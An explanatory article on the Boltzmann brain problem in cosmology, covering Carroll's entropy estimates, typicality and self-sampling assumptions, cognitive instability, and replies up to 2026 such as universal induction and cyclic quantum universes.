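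Dyson, Kleban and Susskind concluded that the standard cosmological model, with a true and lasting cosmological constant, could not be right. Their conclusion depends on a disputed idea about quantum gravity, and physicists also disagree about whether anything really fluctuates in de Sitter space. Even so, Boltzmann's old problem now might affect the model that best fitted the astronomical data.

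In 2004 the cosmologists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo, drawing on Barrow and Tipler's discussion, made the lone brain the standard case. According to *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), they argued that some current cosmological models predict exponentially more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers. An ordinary observer here is one that evolved after a low-entropy beginning and whose memories come from a real outside world.

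### How many Boltzmann brains

Carroll later estimated how much entropy falls when a brain forms. He treated the distant future as a thin gas of photons and gravitons (the particles expected to carry gravity) at the temperature of de Sitter space. The gas's entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant, is roughly its number of particles. Making a brain takes energy that would otherwise be spread over many particles, so the entropy falls by about the brain's mass-energy divided by the energy of one particle.

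Carroll assumed that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, about a gram of matter. Each has a mass-energy of about 10⁹ electronvolts, so the total is about 6 × 10³² electronvolts. Dividing by 10⁻³³ gives an entropy decrease of about 10⁶⁶, so brains appear at a rate of about e^(−10^66). The rate is practically the same per second or per billion years, because changing the unit multiplies it by a factor negligible beside such an exponent.

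Carroll then compared two imaginary universes, each the size of our observable universe. Universe A lasts for about the present age of our universe, and Universe B lasts for the recurrence time of de Sitter space. Both begin with the same big bang and contain the same number of ordinary observers. He let that number range from the number of people who have ever lived on Earth to 10¹⁰⁰ observers for each of 10²⁴ stars.

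| | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about 10¹⁸ seconds | about e^(10^122) seconds |
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Expected Boltzmann brains | practically zero | about e^(10^122) |

The volume and age of universe A, measured in centimetres and seconds, raise the expected number of brains by a factor of roughly 10¹⁰⁰, which does almost nothing to offset a rate of e^(−10^66). In universe B, the lifetime multiplied by the rate is e^(10^122 − 10^66), and subtracting 10⁶⁶ from 10¹²² barely changes the exponent. The exact definition of a brain also matters little. A full human brain has more than a thousand times the mass that Carroll assumed and would require an entropy decrease of about 10⁶⁹, but the entries in the table would stay the same.

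The share of observers who are Boltzmann brains depends on whether such fluctuations happen at all and whether the universe lasts long enough for them. Carroll estimates the necessary time at much more than 10^(10^66) years. In almost any model, this share is therefore very close to either zero or one.

### Which observers are more numerous

Eddington asked what state a universe is in at a date when it contains physicists, whereas Albrecht and Sorbo's successors ask which kind of observer is more numerous over the universe's whole history. Tumulka (2018), in *The Problem of Boltzmann Brains and How Bohmian Mechanics Helps Solve It*, presents the argument that if the universe lasts forever and reaches equilibrium, the overwhelming majority of all brains will be Boltzmann brains. On this argument, we should see what a typical observer sees, and most Boltzmann brains would find themselves surrounded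 by thermal equilibrium, but we find ourselves on a planet with other intelligent beings.

This argument needs a premise that Eddington did not use, the typicality assumption, which says that one should reason as if drawn at random from a stated class of observers. The conclusion depends on the class. If it contains every observer, we can look around, find that we are not typical, and count this against the theory. But if it contains only observers with exactly our present perceptions and memories, looking around cannot tell us whether we are Boltzmann brains, because the Boltzmann brains in that class also seem to see a planet. Carroll wrote in 2008 that in the fluctuation scenario, whatever observations, records and memories one observer has, everything else is almost certainly in equilibrium. Whether anyone could rationally believe a theory with this consequence became a central question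 in later replies.

Counting observers also extends the problem to universes that Eddington's argument does not affect. He proposed a low-entropy beginning as the remedy, and Carroll's universe B already has one. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) describes the problem before disputing it: even if the universe started with low entropy, a long-lived equilibrium afterwards could reproduce all our present data an infinite number of times. The past hypothesis could therefore be true while almost everyone who remembers the evidence for it is a Boltzmann brain.

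## Replies to the argument, 2001–2026

Since 2001, physicists and philosophers have challenged each step in Eddington's argument, including the rule that makes large fluctuations so rare and the claim that we see more order than observers need.

### How much order observers need

The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković defends Boltzmann's hypothesis in *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time* by arguing that nobody knows how large a fluctuation life requires. If the chance of the right molecules coming together in a pond on one planet were about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, life would need a much larger region to arise in, and might have reached the Earth from elsewhere. He also considers the chain of events that led to us, which includes the making of carbon in stars. If it also includes the formation of structure across the whole observable universe, the fluctuation has to be at least that large.

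The pond example does not help Boltzmann. A chance of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to an entropy drop of about 7,000 times Boltzmann's constant, while freezing one gram of water lowers its entropy by nearly 10²³ times that constant. A fluctuation with one planet and extraordinary luck is therefore far more common than one with enough planets to make that luck unnecessary. The chain of events is a better argument, but only if observers have to evolve, because a fluctuation can produce the last event without any of the earlier ones.

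Ćirković also applies the hypothesis to a multiverse of separate domains, nearly all at equilibrium, and estimates how many there must be for one like ours to occur by chance. He takes the highest-entropy state of the matter within our horizon to be a single black hole, whose entropy can be calculated from its surface area. Subtracting the present entropy from this maximum hardly changes it, and he concludes that there must be at least about exp(1.9 × 10^121) domains.

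As with Boltzmann's vast number of regions, this ensures only that a domain like ours exists somewhere. Gryb and Friederich (2025), in *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus*, repeat Eddington's point against it: the entropy of the observable universe appears to be much lower than our existence requires. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so by Ćirković's own figures, if only one part in 10¹¹ of the matter stayed out of the hole, roughly a galaxy's share, the entropy drop would be about 4 × 10^110 instead of 1.9 × 10^121. If one galaxy is enough for observers, such domains outnumber ours by a factor of about exp(1.9 × 10^121).

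In 2001 Ćirković, who refused to call Boltzmann's version anthropic because it implies false records of the past, suggested that a multiverse version would avoid this problem. Because we exist, we would find ourselves in a domain with a suitable big bang, and our evidence about that domain's history would be sound. But this requires that order enter a domain only at its beginning. If domains also fluctuate later, as Boltzmann's probabilities imply, most records are again false.

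By 2002 Ćirković was willing to defend the hypothesis even if our records of the past were false. He argued that Boltzmann and Schuetz had not derived it from any evidence about the past, so losing that evidence could not refute it. He also doubted that anyone had shown that false records require a smaller fluctuation than a real past does. This doubt is misplaced because, as von Weizsäcker pointed out, the past we remember had lower entropy than the present, so a real past would require a larger fluctuation. Ćirković is right that false records wouldn't make the hypothesis false. But Boltzmann learned his mechanics from books and experiments, and without them he would have had no reason to propose it.

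### Which observer to expect to be

In a large enough universe every kind of fluctuation occurs somewhere, so somebody will see a sky full of galaxies even if almost nobody else does. The existence of such an observer therefore can't count for or against a theory of a universe that large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this difficulty in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) with the self-sampling assumption, his version of the typicality assumption. Under this assumption, our observations support a theory if they are common among the observers it predicts, and count against it if they are rare.

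Carroll calculates the probability of finding ordered surroundings in his two imaginary universes, the short-lived A and the long-lived B. The probability is roughly the share of observers who are ordinary, which is about 1 for A and e^(−10^122) for B. Anyone who initially found the two theories comparably plausible should therefore be practically certain of A.

Making a theory's initial probability proportional to the number of observers it contains would cancel this result, since it favours B by a factor of about e^(10^122). Bostrom argued against this rule with the example of a presumptuous philosopher. In the example, physicists have two theories that differ only in how many observers they predict. Before the physicists do any experiment, the philosopher tells them that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

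In 2007 the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argued that it is also presumptuous to assume that we are typical observers. Suppose biochemists calculate a 50 per cent chance that there is life in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if it exists, it includes 10¹² intelligent Jovians. If we treat ourselves as randomly selected from the solar system's intelligent observers, the fact that we are human is strong evidence against the Jovians. With eight billion humans, the probability that the Jovians exist falls to about 0.8 per cent without any observation of Jupiter.

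Hartle and Srednicki proposed that cosmologists state separately what the universe contains and how likely we are to be any particular observer in it. They called the second statement a xerographic distribution. It may assign every observer the same probability, or it may assign all the probability to ordinary observers. In the latter case, a universe where most observers are random fluctuations fits our observations as well as one where most are ordinary.

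The freedom to assume any place in the universe we like would also save Boltzmann's hypothesis from Eddington's objection. A supporter could add a rule that we live in one of the rare fluctuations as large as the observable universe, and the hypothesis would fit everything we see. But the rule's only support would be that it gives the desired answer. The Jovian example shows that "all observers" is too wide a class to reason from, which justifies choosing a narrower class but not choosing our place in the universe at will.

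### Observers with exactly our data

Carroll adopts a narrower class of observers, based on a proposal by the statistician Radford Neal. He argues that we should use everything we know, including our memories and the appearance of our surroundings, and consider ourselves equally likely to be any observer who shares all of it. This avoids the problem with the Jovians, because we already know that we are not Jovians.

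The Boltzmann brain problem remains. The observable universe probably contains no more than one ordinary observer with exactly your data, but a long-lived fluctuating universe will contain a vast number of observers formed by fluctuations who share them. Nearly all of these lack the past they seem to remember.

But if we condition on all our data, the excess order that Eddington cited no longer counts as evidence against the hypothesis. Feynman's test provides no new evidence, because in a fluctuating universe almost everyone who remembers passing it is also a fluctuation. In 2008 Carroll thought observations plainly falsified the prediction that everything beyond our data is in equilibrium, but by 2017 he had concluded that we have no empirical evidence against being in such a fluctuation.

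### Cognitive instability

Carroll therefore needed an argument against these theories that did not depend on observation. Suppose a cosmologist uses astronomical data and the known laws of physics to arrive at a theory in which fluctuated observers dominate. According to the theory, almost everyone with her exact memories is a fluctuation whose apparent knowledge, including the physics and astronomy that led her to the theory, has no connection with the outside world. If the theory is true, she has no good reason to believe it.

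Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert, meaning that it cannot be both true and justifiably believed. He accepts that it might be true, but recommends giving it a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, before considering any evidence. He thinks it is unreasonable to put much trust in a theory if its truth would leave us no right to trust anything.

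Carroll takes seriously the complaint that assuming typicality is presumptuous, but the same complaint can be made against his own rule. The rule lets a cosmologist decide whether the cosmological constant lasts forever, which is a question about the distant future, partly by asking how the answer would affect her own knowledge. Yet the universe might be of a kind that its inhabitants cannot know.

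An observer could keep the theory and assume that she is one of its ordinary observers rather than a random fluctuation. Carroll says this "seems like cheating", because the assumption depends on whether her memories are accurate, which she cannot check. But people in any universe have to trust their memories without an independent check. The instability shows only that she cannot hold both the theory and the view that she is equally likely to be any observer who shares her data, but it does not show which of the two she should give up.

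The choice is easier for Boltzmann's original hypothesis. In universe B, everyone who lives soon after the Big Bang has mostly accurate records, because the theory includes a low-entropy beginning. In Boltzmann's universe, accurate records of a long past occur only in fluctuations much deeper than the records themselves require. If we assume that our records are accurate, we have to accept an enormous coincidence that the hypothesis does not explain.

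### The charge of self-contradiction

In *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, the physicists Carlo Rovelli and David Wolpert reject the inference instead of the theory. They agree that we are probably Boltzmann brains given only the laws of physics and our present data, but object that nobody can discover those laws from data about a single moment, because a law relates conditions at different times. We have access to other times only through records and memories.

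Anyone who trusts the records that support the laws of physics must also accept that the recorded past happened, and therefore that they are not a Boltzmann brain. Without that trust, they have no evidence for the laws, and the argument can't begin. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the usual reasoning to convicting a man on the evidence of one security video while hiding a second that clears him.

A critic might reply that the laws hold whether or not we know them, and that under those laws most observers with our data are fluctuations. Rovelli and Wolpert answer that the probability in question is a degree of belief, which has to depend on what we have reason to trust.

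This is a strong objection to anyone who sincerely concludes "I am probably a Boltzmann brain". It is weaker against Carroll, who assumes a theory only to show that it destroys its own support. They find much the same conflict as Carroll, but keep the cosmological model that he gives up.

Rovelli and Wolpert also describe a version of the hypothesis to which their objection does not apply. In this version, the fluctuation reached its lowest entropy exactly 500 years ago and entropy has risen ever since, so our memories and laboratory records are reliable and we can learn the laws of physics from them. No present data could confirm or refute this version, and they put it among the countless untestable possibilities that scientists ignore. Moving the low point back to 13 billion years ago gives the past hypothesis, which they accept because it agrees with a great deal of cosmological data.

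But by Boltzmann's probabilities, the 500-year version is overwhelmingly more likely than the 13-billion-year one, and the cosmological data are present records that could exist in either. Rovelli and Wolpert therefore need another reason to prefer the longer history, and they argue that it belongs to a coherent picture of the world that makes successful predictions. Scientists usually reason this way, but it means setting Boltzmann's probabilities aside when judging the past.

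Wolpert and Rovelli returned to the problem in 2025 with Jordan Scharnhorst. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes their solution as a choice of starting beliefs, in which we are as uncertain as possible about the history of the universe given some large-scale information about two moments, the Big Bang and the present. Ebtekar and colleagues find this choice unjustified because we cannot directly observe the universe at either moment. The information about the Big Bang also plays the role of the past hypothesis, so the solution would not persuade someone who doubts that hypothesis.

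### Induction instead of counting

Ebtekar and colleagues, who study machine learning, regard Boltzmann brains as an example of a "No Free Lunch" theorem. Such theorems show that no method of prediction beats chance on average over all possible patterns. If you consider every possible sequence of observations equally likely, then even after a million orderly observations, every continuation is still equally likely. You should therefore expect the order to dissolve at once, as it would for a Boltzmann brain, even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains.

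Knowing the laws of physics does not help much. Someone who knows them but considers every state of the universe equally likely has beliefs that match thermal equilibrium and stay that way. Ebtekar and colleagues then give this person a gigabyte of memory whose contents are known at the start. She can now record measurements, but her beliefs about the universe can never differ from equilibrium by more than a gigabyte's worth of entropy. That is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin, under a ten-trillionth of the entropy difference between a gram of ice and a gram of water.

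Their remedy is universal induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced our observations and gives shorter programs more weight. A program that produces an orderly world and keeps it going is usually shorter than one that stops at this particular moment. Drawing on earlier work by Marcus Hutter and Markus Müller, they conclude that even observers who know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will regard themselves as ordinary, and that cosmologists therefore should not judge a model by how many Boltzmann brains it contains.

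Müller defends a more radical version in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026), an adversarial collaboration in which the two set out their disagreement. He holds that a person at a given moment is a pattern of information, called a self state, and is not located in any particular body. The same pattern may occur in an ordinary brain and in many Boltzmann brains, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them you are. You can still ask what you will experience next. Müller takes universal induction to give the objective chances of each possible next experience, and these greatly favour experience continuing as normal over disintegration, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

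The philosopher Kelvin McQueen objected that a self state includes more than its owner is aware of. Müller had used the example of an insect near the edge of a table, whose nervous system may carry traces of the edge although the insect does not notice it. McQueen argued that the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might likewise carry traces of the surrounding chaos, which would make the brain's disintegration predictable and therefore likely. Müller replied that in nearly all such fluctuations the brain and its surroundings are almost uncorrelated, because any correlation would be extra order and would make the fluctuation rarer.

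McQueen and Müller agreed that two questions need more work. One is what Müller's probabilities are probabilities of, if no lasting self moves from one state to the next. The other is how people should use them when they know only part of their own self state.

Both papers hold that expectations should come from induction rather than from counting copies, so neither calculates a person's chance of being a Boltzmann brain. This rule implies that the frequencies in a physical theory do not determine what its inhabitants should expect. A supporter of Boltzmann could adopt it and expect the order around us to continue. But that expectation would come entirely from the preference for short programs, and chance fluctuation would still not explain why there is so much order.

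### A universe that repeats itself

Eddington also assumed that a universe in equilibrium spends time in each macrostate in proportion to the volume of microstates in that macrostate. Gryb and Friederich doubt that cosmologists can define a suitable volume for the universe as a whole. They argue that the universe's overall scale has no observable meaning and remove it from the equations. The natural measure of volume then changes with time, and in their model of particles attracting one another by gravity, smooth early states are typical. If they are right, there is no basis for either Eddington's calculation or Boltzmann's claim that chance will eventually produce a world like ours.

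Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, keep a fixed measure of volume but construct an eternal universe that does not spend time in each set of states in proportion to the set's volume. Like Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, they assume a finite number of independent quantum states. Each part of the universe's quantum state with a definite energy behaves like a clock hand turning at a constant speed that depends on its energy. In general, the hands never all return exactly to their starting positions, and over a very long time they come close to every possible arrangement. But if all the speeds are whole-number multiples of one basic speed, the hands all return to their starting positions after a fixed period. The universe then repeats the same history forever and never reaches most of the other arrangements.

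If this history includes a moment of extremely low entropy, that moment recurs in every cycle. The effect is like moving all 100 molecules in the earlier box to the left side every 1,000 steps. The box would then be in that state at least once every 1,000 steps, instead of about once every 10³⁰ steps.

Carroll and colleagues simulated a small system with 111 independent states, divided into macrostates of 1, 10 and 100. They chose the energies as random whole multiples of a basic unit and started the system in the smallest macrostate. Its entropy rose almost to the maximum and stayed there with slight dips, then fell back to its starting value once per period. In the cosmological version, the low point is the Big Bang, and entropy rises on both sides of it, as in Boltzmann's fluctuations.

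Small fluctuations are as frequent as before during the long equilibrium between one low point and the next. Boltzmann brains are rare only because the cycle ends before many can form. From Carroll's earlier estimate of how often brains appear, the paper calculates that the period must be shorter than about e^(10^66), in any ordinary unit of time. It also estimates that the period must be at least about 10¹⁰ years.

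The period could easily be long enough for Boltzmann brains to dominate again. It would be about e^(10^122) if the basic unit of energy were some ordinary energy divided by the number of independent states. The authors consider a much shorter period reasonable, partly because enormous numbers of states might share the same energy. They have not yet shown how space and time would emerge from such a quantum state.

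The model therefore needs energies that fit together exactly or almost exactly, a sufficiently short period and a starting state of extremely low entropy. The authors write that they "have no idea" why the energies or the starting state should be like this. Boltzmann had hoped that chance would explain the low entropy. The model instead assumes a low-entropy starting state, as his assumption A did, although in the model this state returns in every cycle.
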